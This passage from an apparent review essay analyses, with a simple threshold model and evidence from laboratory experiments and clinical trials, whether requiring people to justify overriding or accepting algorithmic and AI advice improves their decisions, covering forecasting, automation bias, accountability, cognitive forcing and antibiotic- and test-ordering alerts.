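The model also omits the benefit of written reasons to other readers. The next doctor might learn about the patient's earlier bleeding, or the developers might learn what data their system lacks. The person who types the reason does all the work but gets little of this benefit. If the benefit is large, requiring reasons could be worthwhile even though it makes the decisions themselves slightly worse.

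Finally, the cost $c$ is the same for right and wrong overrides. That is realistic when the person picks a reason from a menu, because a bad reason takes as many clicks as a good one. If wrong overrides are harder to justify, the extra cost acts like the penalty $d$, because the person is more likely to incur it when she is more likely to be wrong. But right overrides can also be the harder ones to justify, since a correct gut feeling may take longer to put into words than an overconfident colleague's plausible mistake. The requirement would then deter the person with the correct gut feeling more than the overconfident colleague.

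### Recommendations that change preferences

In the model so far, the hospital chooses $c$ and $d$. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, argue that a recommendation can create a penalty like $d$ on its own, because people treat it as the default and feel worse about mistakes they make when they depart from it.

They consider a choice between a safe and a risky action, such as detaining or releasing a defendant. A judge who considers a needless detention and a harmful release equally bad will release anyone who is less than 50% likely to cause harm. If an algorithm recommends detention, and a harmful release against this recommendation would feel twice as bad to her, she will release only defendants whose risk is below one third. This is the threshold formula with $c = 0$ and $d = L$, under which she must be two thirds likely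 to be right before she overrides the algorithm.

The recommendation may also reflect information she doesn't have, in which case she *should* think the defendant riskier after the algorithm recommends detention. McLaughlin and Spiess study the additional caution that remains after she has updated her beliefs correctly.

They suggest two sources for it, one institutional and one psychological. Institutionally, a doctor whose patient comes to harm may have to show that she followed accepted practice, and a manager can more easily explain a bad hire if the algorithm recommended the candidate. These penalties are often lopsided, because nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done if released. The psychological source is described by prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes relative to a reference point and give extra weight to losses. If the recommendation sets the reference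 point and losses count double, then $d = L$ even if nobody else learns of the mistake. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* adds evidence from real courts, attributing part of bail judges' response to algorithms to a change in the cost of certain decisions.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger penalty makes people follow recommendations at least as often and never improves their decisions. In some settings, any recommendation is worse than none, because the person stops using information that only she has. However, the proof assumes that she interprets the evidence correctly, as the calibrated person in the worked example does. It doesn't apply to someone who overstates $q$, for whom a penalty can improve decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess allow a similar exception when the decision-maker and the designer already disagree about how bad each mistake is.

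This suggests that requiring reasons may be a greater burden than it appears. If a hospital reads the reasons for overrides only after something has gone wrong, it has introduced a $d$ as well as a $c$, and $d$ may well be larger.

### Costs and rewards on the other side

One way to avoid favouring the AI is to require a reason for deferring too. If that reason costs $c'$, the threshold becomes

$$q > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c - c'}{2L}$$

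If agreeing and disagreeing both require reasons, at equal cost, the costs cancel, and the person again follows whichever side she thinks is more likely to be right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists documented reasons for both agreement and disagreement among its remedies for uncritical reliance, much as Jongsma and Sand would. Unfortunately, at $0.3L$ each, reasons for all 100 disagreements in the example would cost as much as 30 wrong decisions, which is how many the AI gets wrong. Requiring reasons for both also doesn't help the overconfident person, who goes back to 62 unless writing the reasons improves her judgement.

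Deferring to an AI can carry a penalty even when no rule imposes one. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to identify blurred images with the help of an AI that was right 85% of the time. They answered first and could then switch to the AI's answer. An evaluator's scores affected who would be invited back at double pay. Some workers learned that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, and others that the evaluator would also see how often they switched. Making switches visible reduced them from 30.5% to 26.2% of cases, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%, even though the workers knew the evaluator had been told to judge them only on how accurate they would be if rehired. When returning workers later rated each other, they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer.

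So a record that colleagues can read might discourage physicians from overriding the AI or from accepting its advice, depending on what it shows. Physicians may override less if it shows their reasons for overriding, and more, to look independent, if it shows how often each of them accepts the advice.

Holstein and colleagues tested bonuses for solving problems without an AI's help. They gave 180 participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants chose between accepting the AI's answer and classifying the image themselves. The baseline group earned 6p for each correct answer. A second group earned 3p, plus a 3p bonus for each image they classified correctly on their own. A third group also earned 3p, with a 6p bonus available only when the AI's confidence was low.

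The blanket bonus cut the share of images on which people accepted the AI's answer from 51% to 13%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 64.3% to 63.2%. The targeted bonus raised accuracy slightly, to 65.3%, and raised it much more on the images where people tend to beat the AI (from 49.9% to 57.3%), though participants finished fewer images. Some people also gamed the bonuses by choosing to "solve" an image and then giving the AI's answer. With the blanket bonus, participants who chose to solve an image gave the same answer as the AI 45% of the time, compared with 17% at baseline. They must have reached some of these answers on their own, but several participants said they copied the AI for the money. People could presumably game a requirement to give reasons by pasting in the same sentence every time.

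### When to automate and when to assist

Targeting the cost requires identifying the cases where people should defer. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, do this by measuring how often people are right at each level of the AI's confidence. Suppose an AI gives a statement a probability $x$ of being true, and its probabilities are accurate on average. Copying the AI is then right with probability $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger. Let $V(x)$ be the probability that a person who sees $x$ answers correctly. The designer should automate the case if $V(x)$ is below the accuracy of copying, and otherwise leave it to the person.

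To use this method, the designer doesn't need to know *why* people err, because overconfidence, distrust of AI and laziness all show up in $V(x)$. But the method assumes that people respond to the probability they see and not to how the designer arrived at it.

They tested the method on fact-checking. About 1,500 participants each judged 30 statements from a database built from Wikipedia. They saw GPT-4o's probability for each statement and could search the web. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%). When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they improved on the AI in those cases. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying it.

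New participants then tried five arrangements:

| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every case | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| People decide every case | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide every case | One of three probabilities | 72.5% |
| The AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Only the average for their cases | 74.7% |
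| The AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The AI's probability | 74.9% |

Letting people overrule the AI everywhere did 2.6 percentage points worse than the best arrangement. Once the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the rest made almost no difference. Collaboration in the usual sense, where a person weighs the AI's view against her own, therefore added very little here, and dividing up the cases helped more.

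These participants resembled the overconfident person in the worked example. Of the statements they declared definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI's information would raise it by only 0.1 points. In an earlier study that Agarwal also co-wrote, radiologists by contrast judged their own information roughly correctly but gave the AI's too little weight. This distinction doesn't matter much for the threshold model, because someone who overrates herself and someone who underrates the AI both overstate $q$, and a cost on overriding works against either error.

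In the model, automation means an infinite $c$ when the AI is confident and a $c$ of zero otherwise. Many hospitals want a physician to make every final decision, so they can't automate the confident cases, but they could require reasons for overriding the AI only in those cases. Suppose that the AI's confidence correctly picks out the first 70 cases in the worked example, and that overriding costs $0.3L$ in those cases and nothing in the other 30. The calibrated person and the overconfident person would both get 74, and neither would write any reasons. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test required reasons, so this is an extrapolation. The weakness of this rule is that broken-leg cases can occur when the AI is confident, and the physician would then have to justify overriding it.

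Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026. With web access, it got 86.4% of a sample of statements right on its own. If people made every decision after seeing its probabilities, accuracy would fall to an estimated 83.0%. The best division of labour would still give people 13.9% of the cases, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. These estimates assume that people respond to a given probability from Sol as they did to one from GPT-4o. They might trust a stronger model more, in which case giving them the final decision would reduce accuracy less.

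More trust also carries a risk. Using seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which an AI's large advantage weakens people's efforts to correct it. As the AI improves, people also have fewer correct overrides to make, and a flat cost of giving reasons that was useful with a weaker system may prevent most of them.

### A cost on the AI's dissent

The same reasoning applies to the AI's side. Let $r$ be the probability that the AI is right, given that it disagrees with the person. Let $k$ be the cost of a dissent, such as the minutes a physician spends reading the evidence. If she always adopts the AI's answer when she sees a dissent, showing it is worthwhile when

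$$r > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{k}{2L}$$

Writing reasons is no burden to an AI, and a language model can produce a page of them with very little compute. Requiring reasons from the AI will therefore not reduce its weak dissents as it reduces the human's weak overrides. The designer has to add a separate check on weak dissents, such as withholding any dissent below a threshold.

Here is what different thresholds would do in the worked example, for a person who follows every dissent she sees and otherwise keeps her own answer:

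| Threshold for showing a dissent | Dissents shown | False alarms | Correct dissents withheld | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| $k = 0.3L$ ($r > 0.65$) | 70 | 13 | 13 | 74 |
| $k = 0.5L$ ($r > 0.75$) | 40 | 4 | 34 | 62 |

A moderate threshold removes more than half of the false alarms and protects the cases where she was more likely to be right. A higher one nearly eliminates false alarms, but it keeps the AI from speaking up in 30 cases where it was right 70% of the time. The last row has the fewest right answers, even though it looks best on false alarm rate alone.

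The best threshold also depends on how often she adopts the AI's answer. If she does so only a share $s$ of the time, regardless of who is right, the condition becomes $r > 1/2 + k/(2sL)$. With $k = 0.3L$ and $s = 0.5$, the AI would have to be 80% likely to be right. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) proposes an advisor of roughly this kind, which estimates how likely a particular person is to accept a contradicting recommendation and withholds advice that isn't worth giving. One drawback is that people who ignore good advice would get less of it. Another is that if the AI withholds a dissent, nobody can later find in the record that it objected.

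False alarms can also reduce $s$ over time. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who can respond to only a limited number of high-risk predictions, and relates this limit to alert fatigue, where people respond less to systems that raise many false alarms. The harm from a weak dissent therefore includes the good dissents that people later ignore.

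McLaughlin and Spiess make a similar proposal based on the penalty $d$. A recommendation that people feel obliged to follow can do harm when the AI is unsure, so they propose that the system give a neutral response in those cases. They prove that, if the neutral response carries no penalty, some policy of this kind does at least as well as either the person or the machine alone. Their follow-up with an online hiring task, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), classifies people partly by what they would decide with no recommendation, because a system that stays silent leaves that decision unchanged.

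The effect of withholding a dissent depends on what the physician sees instead. The message "The system is unsure" leaves her with her own judgement, but a blank screen could mean either that the system is unsure or that it agrees with her. If she assumes that it agrees, she may become more confident in exactly the cases where the designer withheld a dissent.

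## Laboratory experiments that ask people for reasons

The threshold model predicts that making people give reasons for overrides will help those who override too often and hurt those who already judge well. Sales forecasting is a good place to test this because software produces a forecast, a person decides whether to change it, and the actual sales later show whether the change made the forecast more accurate.

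### Reasons for changing a forecast

The most direct test comes from Goodwin (2000), in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment*. Statistical forecasts extrapolate from past sales, so they can miss the effect of a special event that a person can see coming, such as a promotion. But earlier research had found that people also changed reliable forecasts for no good reason, and ignored forecasts that would have made an ideal starting point. Goodwin tried three remedies:

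- The statistical forecast stood unless the person explicitly asked to change it.
- The person had to record a reason for changing it.
- The person entered an adjustment to the forecast (say, "add 50 units") instead of a new forecast.

Making the statistical forecast the default improved accuracy, and so did requiring a reason. Asking for adjustments was less successful.

The 48 participants forecast sales one period ahead. Those who had to give a reason picked it from a list, and this had a large effect:

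| | Share of forecasts changed | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| People change forecasts freely | 85% | 10% |
| People must pick a reason for each change | 35% | 3.6% |
| Nobody changes the statistical forecast | 0% | 2.8% |

Letting people change forecasts freely added about 7.2 percentage points to the median error, and the list of reasons removed 6.4 of those points. People would still have done slightly better by leaving every forecast unchanged.

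I̶t is doubtful that the participants learned much about sales by picking an item from a menu.

The extra step may simply have discouraged idle changes. The default condition supports this explanation, since it improved accuracy without asking for a reason. But a person who reads a list of acceptable reasons may also notice that she has none of them. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, recommends documentation partly because it makes overriding harder, a benefit that comes from the effort of giving reasons rather than from the reasons themselves.

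Professional forecasters also make many needless changes. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected over 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies and sat in on the meetings where managers approved changes. Staff adjusted 75% of the forecasts on average. They adjusted 91% at a food manufacturer but only about 8% at a retailer, whose four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week.

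Outside the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. If the forecasters had made only their downward adjustments, the reduction would have been more than 20 points. Over a third of their upward adjustments went in the wrong direction, which Fildes and Goodwin put down to optimism. Small adjustments did little good and sometimes did harm, while large ones tended to help. Their explanation is that a large change takes nerve, because senior managers may come asking if it goes badly, so people make one only when they have good information. That would be the model's penalty $d$, working without any form to fill in. (Large changes might also help just because big events are easier to foresee.)

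Fildes and Goodwin advise forecasters never to adjust a forecast without recording an explicit reason, but they also give grounds for doubting that this would stop many bad adjustments. People are very good at inventing explanations for random movements in a graph. In one of their examples, a forecaster attributes a jump in sales to customers stocking up before a price increase. He says customers didn't stock up before the previous year's increase because interest rates were high. Recorded reasons would be more useful later, when the company could check which kinds had tended to precede good adjustments. In a survey, 69% of companies claimed to record reasons, but none of the four that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively.

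The retailer's case shows another use for a record. Its upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%, but the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand and calling the result a forecast. A note reading "extra stock" would have kept other managers from mistaking the number for expected sales, even though it wouldn't have changed the forecasters' decision.

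In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that people's adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias improved them. A company can make this correction without asking anyone for a reason, provided that its forecasters' errors are consistent and it eventually learns the actual outcomes.

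### Answering for one's performance

People who monitor an automated system often accept the system's output instead of checking for themselves, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured this bias in 80 students who flew simulated flights. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their instruments were always right.

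In six events, the aid announced nothing. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without one missed 0.18. In six other events, the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and the students followed the aid 3.92 times. Only one student never did. Yet they didn't have an inflated view of the aid. They guessed that its recommendations were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Correcting their beliefs about its accuracy would probably have made them follow it more. (The aid was still worth having. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, against 84 without it.)

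Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested whether accountability helps people who use an automated aid. According to Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, participants had to justify their strategies and outcomes in simulated flights. They missed fewer events, followed fewer wrong recommendations and performed better overall. The benefit came from making people answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These flight tasks involve several jobs at once, including keeping a symbol on a moving target, so a student who expects questions only about her steering has little reason to check the gauges herself instead of leaving them to the aid.

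Holding people accountable for something other than accuracy can even make them defer more. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, asked people to estimate the value of a house, showed them an estimate from an algorithm or an estate agent, and let them revise their own. Some participants were deciding whether to sell the house, while others were reporting its value on a loan application, where they could expect more scrutiny. When participants weren't told how accurate the advisor was, the loan applicants relied on the algorithm more than the sellers did. In a follow-up, participants whose goal was to be objective preferred the algorithm over the agent more strongly than those whose goal was to be accurate.

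A person who expects to justify herself may follow an algorithm because it looks impartial, which is no reason to think it's right. The evidence for this is fairly indirect, because a loan application differs from a sale in more than the pressure to justify oneself, and because Aghazadeh and colleagues measured how far people moved towards the advice, not whether it made them more accurate.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, cites a review which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know who the audience will be. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they can just say it. People who answer to a hospital that has just spent a lot of money on an AI system already know its views.

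*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, had the most realistic participants of these experiments and the least encouraging result. Imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect on their performance in simulated flights. Pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the experiment had not assigned that feeling, and careful pilots may well both feel more accountable and check more. Perhaps pilots already expect to answer for their flying, so an experimenter can't make them feel much more accountable. The same might be true of physicians.

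There is little other evidence. Shah and Bliss, in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (2017), had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, except among those whom the experimenters held accountable. When Wilkins reviewed research on accountability and automation two years later, he found only this experiment and the one by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. He then ran his own with 40 people playing a computer game. He told half of them to expect an interview afterwards and the other half that he wasn't collecting data. The two groups' scores differed significantly, but people who think nobody is recording their game may not try very hard.

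### Responsibility without a choice

Cummings worries that a computer interface can be a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves from what they do through it. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Don't blame me*. In their experiment, 274 people watched videos of an autonomous delivery drone that ran into trouble, and had up to seven seconds to choose a response. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI left six, four, two or one of them selectable. Participants could also reject them all.

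People with a single selectable action chose more accurately and faster than everyone else. They also felt less responsible when the drone crashed in the final video, where no action could have saved it. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six, but were no more accurate than them. The accuracy gain depended on the AI never ruling out the right action when there was one. If it had sometimes done so, people would have repeated its mistakes, because they very rarely rejected every option.

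Faas and colleagues asked all participants open questions about their reasoning after each decision. Because everyone got these questions, the experiment can't show what effect they had. But the participants with one option felt less responsible even though they had explained every choice. A hospital that combines a hard stop with a text box might likewise get written explanations from people who don't feel the decisions were theirs.

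### Making people think before they accept advice

Designers can also try to make people think without asking them to explain their reasoning. Cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists, interrupt quick, habitual judgement at the moment of decision. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 online workers. For each pictured meal, the workers had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended a swap and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

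Some workers saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, in some cases with a statement of its confidence. The forcing designs made them click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer first and then revise. These designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the results combine them:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
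| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced overreliance, though people still did much worse than people with no AI on the meals where the AI was wrong. A gain of 19 points on that quarter of the meals should have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points, but it rose by only 1. The workers must have done worse when the AI was right, with an accuracy of roughly 67% instead of 72%, if these averages can be combined in this way. On those figures, forcing people to think raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. With a much better AI, the same design would probably lower accuracy.

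Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the workers' dislike of the forcing designs was mild. The evidence for the conclusion is mostly correlational. Trust in the AI and willingness to use the system were lower where people did better at handling wrong advice. Between the forcing designs as a group and the simpler ones, only perceived complexity differed significantly (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Willingness to use the system frequently was 3.62 against 3.78, a difference that could be chance.

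When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people find the right ingredient whether or not they enjoyed demanding mental work. Finding the right substitute as well was harder, and only those who enjoyed such work improved significantly at it, from 2% to 11%.

Reflective questions come closer to asking for reasons. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compares several interfaces for high-stakes decisions and reports that such questions led users to examine the AI's reasoning more critically. Users who instead saw the AI's past performance still tended to follow its advice when it was wrong.

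The kind of reason people are asked for may matter a great deal. In experiments from 1980, the psychologist Asher Koriat and his colleagues had people answer general knowledge questions and state how confident they were. Writing reasons for and against the possible answers made their confidence more realistic. When people wrote just one reason after choosing an answer, it helped only if the reason contradicted their choice, presumably because they had already thought of a reason in favour.

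An override box normally asks for a reason in favour of the override. If Koriat's result applies here, giving that reason will expose few of the physician's mistakes, and any effect the box has will come mainly from the extra effort of filling it in. The box could instead ask, "What is the best reason to think the AI is right?", which would take no longer to answer and might do more good. The system could also supply the opposing reasons itself. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing people reasons why the AI may be wrong when they trust it highly.

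### Three rules that nobody has compared

A hospital could require reasons only for overriding the AI, only for agreeing with it, or for every decision. No experiment appears to compare these rules directly. Existing experiments test approximations of each rule separately, on different tasks and with people who started out making different mistakes.

Goodwin's experiment is good evidence for requiring people to give reasons for overrides when they override far too often. The same rule would be a mistake in Skitka's flight task, where students followed about two thirds of the recommendations that their instruments contradicted. They should have overridden those recommendations, and having to give a reason would have made that harder.

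The closest evidence on requiring reasons for agreement is the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, whose designs made accepting advice slower but asked for no reasons. The requirement is also ambiguous. Suppose that a physician and an AI agree from the start in 80 of 100 cases, and that she overrides it in 12 of the other 20. She must give 88 reasons if "agreement" includes every case where her final answer matches the AI's, but only 8 if it means the cases where she changed her mind. The narrower rule targets deference with far fewer reasons, but it would miss any case where both made the same mistake from the start. It would also require her to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Either version would have discouraged Goodwin's forecasters from leaving good forecasts alone.

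Requiring reasons for every decision can only work by improving people's thinking, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's result suggests that this is possible. But their participants were held accountable for their performance over a session of simulated flights, which is different from typing a hundred explanations a day. A physician who had to write that many might start having a language model write them.

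A useful experiment would randomly assign people to one of the three rules or to no rule, record their answers before they see the advice, and include one task where people override too much and another where they defer too much. Another group should copy out a fixed sentence before overriding. If copying works as well as explaining, the benefit comes from the effort rather than the reasons. The results from Goodwin's default condition hint that much of the benefit might come from effort.

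### From students to physicians

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers with little at stake. Buçinca's workers earned $2.50 each, and the best performer in each batch got another $3. If the threshold model is right, picking reasons from a list would change far fewer decisions about tumours than it did about imaginary sales.

Higher stakes don't remove the influence of advice, however. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the stakes and whether people received AI advice. The advice made people much less willing to suspend judgement, and the stakes didn't significantly change this. Advice also lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points without stakes and 11 with them, which suggests that people were somewhat more careful with the advice when they had something to lose.

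The experiments also needed questions with known answers so that researchers could count errors. This usually made the AI's mistakes easy to catch. Skitka's students had instruments that were never wrong, and Buçinca's simulated AI overlooked an ingredient that was visible in the picture. Such tasks mostly measure whether people check the evidence in front of them. But a physician may examine an ambiguous scan as carefully as she can, write down an honest reason for her judgment, and still be wrong.

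## Clinical trials of required reasons

Several randomised trials with real patients have tested prompts that make clinicians explain their decisions. Most of the systems are simple ones that apply a rule, such as "no antibiotics for a cold", or calculate a risk from the patient's record. Only one, a tool in Kenyan clinics, uses a language model. The trials are therefore better evidence about the burden of justification than about modern AI.

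### A reason that colleagues can read

*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known trial, which covered prescribing for colds, acute bronchitis and flu. Viruses cause most of these illnesses and antibiotics don't help against viruses, but many clinicians prescribe them anyway. The 18-month trial included 248 clinicians in 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles.

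Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013), in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, set out the three interventions in advance:

- *Accountable justification.* A clinician who ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses had to deal with a prompt for a written reason.
- *Suggested alternatives.* A clinician who entered the diagnosis saw a list of other treatments, along with leaflets to print for the patient.
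- *Peer comparison.* Every month or two, each clinician got an email with her own rate of unnecessary prescribing. The subject line told her either that she was a top performer or that she was not and was prescribing too many unnecessary antibiotics.

The researchers randomised whole practices to every combination of the three interventions, from none to all. Each intervention therefore ran in about half of the practices, and the analysis adjusted for the other two. All clinicians, including those in the control practices, took a short online course on the guidelines.

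The justification prompt began with a short summary of the guideline. To go ahead, the clinician ticked a box and typed her reason in her own words. The prompt warned her that the text would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If she typed nothing, the record would read "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If she cancelled the order, no note appeared in the record. The prompt did not appear for patients with other illnesses that might make the guideline a poor fit.

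A clinician could prescribe without typing anything. Persell and colleagues describe the prompt as resetting the default, meaning the option that requires no special action, but the clinician still had the final say.

| | Rate of unnecessary prescribing when the interventions ended | Rate a year later |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
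| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Unnecessary prescribing also fell in the control practices during the trial, so some of the fall in every group would probably have happened without any prompts or emails. The clinicians had volunteered and knew that researchers were counting their prescriptions.

Accountable justification and peer comparison had statistically significant effects, but suggested alternatives didn't. One plausible explanation is that the list of alternatives made it easier to refuse an antibiotic but no harder to prescribe one. The designers thought that clinicians often prescribe because patients want to leave with something, and the list gave them something else to offer. Clinicians could ignore it without consequence and without colleagues finding out. In terms of the threshold model, the visible reason added a deterrent to overriding the guideline, and the list didn't.

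It would be easy to make too much of this contrast, though.

When the interventions ended, the prescribing rate in practices with the list was 7.4%, much closer to the 6.1% in practices with the justification prompt than to the 14.2% in control practices. An earlier pilot of the same three interventions, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found no significant effect of any of them on prescribing for these illnesses. Overall prescribing in the pilot fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, which left little room for a prompt to reduce it further.

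The rates in the table come from a follow-up study reported in CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. (CIDRAP is an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota that also publishes news.) In the year after the researchers ended the interventions, the gap between the justification practices and the control practices shrank from 8.1 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. The gap for peer comparison shrank from 9.4 points to 5.5 and remained significant.

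Most of the effect vanished after the prompts were removed, as you'd expect if having to write a reason had deterred clinicians from prescribing these antibiotics rather than convinced them that the drugs were pointless. The researchers suggest that clinicians quickly noticed when the prompts stopped, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of how they saw themselves.

The trial was also an easy test for required reasons. Given these diagnoses and the exclusion of complicated patients, a clinician who overrides the guideline is nearly always wrong, so almost anything that discourages overrides will improve decisions. The clinician also has little at stake, since much of the harm from an unnecessary antibiotic, such as the spread of resistant bacteria, falls on other people. Even a small deterrent could therefore change many of her decisions. The result doesn't show how requiring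 a visible reason would affect a radiologist who is right in half of her disagreements with an AI.

### Tests and drugs for older patients

*Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (Persell, Petito and colleagues, 2024) describes BEAGLE, a trial of similar prompts with 371 clinicians in 60 practices of one Chicago-area health system. All the clinicians got a brief course on overtesting and overtreatment, and half of the practices also had pop-up alerts for 18 months.

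The alerts targeted three practices. The first was PSA testing, a blood test for prostate cancer, in men aged 76 or older who had never had the disease. The second was urine testing in women aged 65 or older with no specific symptom on record. The third was overtreatment of diabetes in patients aged 75 or older, defined as taking drugs that can cause dangerously low blood sugar when their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was already below 7%.

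Each alert described possible harms and what other professionals do or recommend. The PSA alert, for instance, included a statement that most of the clinicians' colleagues rarely or never ordered the test for men over 75. A clinician who ordered a PSA or urine test anyway was asked for a reason, which then appeared in the chart under the heading "Testing Justification". If she left it blank, the chart showed "No justification given". The diabetes alert didn't include this request.

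| Annual rate per 100 eligible patients | Written reason | Alerts and course | Course only | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA testing | Yes | 32.0 → 28.5 | 28.2 → 32.4 | −8.7 |
| Urine testing without a specific reason | Yes | 33.7 → 24.2 | 27.3 → 24.9 | −5.5 |
| Diabetes overtreatment | No | 20.0 → 16.7 | 15.9 → 15.9 | −1.4 |

The PSA result is the largest, but most of the difference comes from a rise in testing in the practices without alerts. After adjustment, testing went up by 8.2 in those practices and barely changed (−0.4) in the practices with alerts. The practices with alerts had also started with more testing because of a minor error in the randomisation, although the analysis adjusted for this.

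The urine result is harder to interpret. A test counted as unnecessary only if the record contained no specific reason for it, so a clinician could improve her figures by recording the patient's symptoms and ordering the same test. Persell and colleagues acknowledge this. They also counted all urinalyses, whatever the reason, and these fell by only 1.0 per 100 women. The two figures have different denominators and can't be compared directly, but much of the improvement seems to have come from better records rather than less testing. Better records may still be useful, since the next doctor can see why the test was done.

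Diabetes overtreatment fell least, and it was the only target without a text box.

The text box may not be the reason, however, because stopping a drug that a patient has used for years is harder than not ordering a test. Stopping it can also leave the patient's blood sugar poorly controlled. Among patients whose diabetes had been tightly controlled, the number with poor control (an HbA1c above 9%) went from 5 of 499 to 22 of 782 in the practices with alerts, and from 10 of 406 to 11 of 668 in the others. The adjusted difference was small (0.47 per 100 patients) but statistically significant. Emergency visits for high blood sugar or urinary infections didn't increase.

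*Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (HealthDay, 2025) reports that the reduction in urine testing lasted through the year after the alerts ended, but the reduction in PSA testing did not. Writing down a symptom may be an easier habit to keep than resisting a test, though that is a guess.

### A reason that has to satisfy a pharmacist

In both of those trials, the clinician could type anything and go ahead. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe what happened when they and their colleagues tried something much closer to a hard stop.

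The alert concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already phoned clinicians who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians kept doing so. From August 2006, the researchers randomised 1,971 clinicians, nearly all resident physicians, to keep getting the phone calls or to get a new alert that blocked the order.

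Clinicians saw an alert that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". They could override it by phoning the pharmacy to explain or by entering one particular reason, that the antibiotic was to prevent a type of pneumonia that mostly affects people with weak immune systems. They entered that reason for just seven alerts.

With the block, clinicians dropped the order after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 cases in the control group where the alert would have appeared. An order counted as dropped if the clinician didn't place it again within ten minutes. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but the groups still differed at the end.

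The researchers also looked every month for patients who had gone without a drug they needed, and found four. One patient got the antibiotic three days late, and a critically ill patient never got it as a preventive treatment. Two others got their warfarin one and three days late. None of the four seems to have had an infection or a clot as a result, but the hospital's ethics board still stopped the trial early. The board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical, because it was so sure the alert would work that it didn't want to deprive the control group of it.

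The alerts in that group involved only 52 patients, so four is about 8% of them. Some of the delays presumably also counted as successes on the main measure, because a success meant that the clinician didn't place the order again within ten minutes, even if it was necessary. Strom and Schinnar say it isn't clear whether the harm from the delays outweighed the benefit of fewer dangerous combinations, since nobody had checked how many of the patients who got both drugs went on to bleed.

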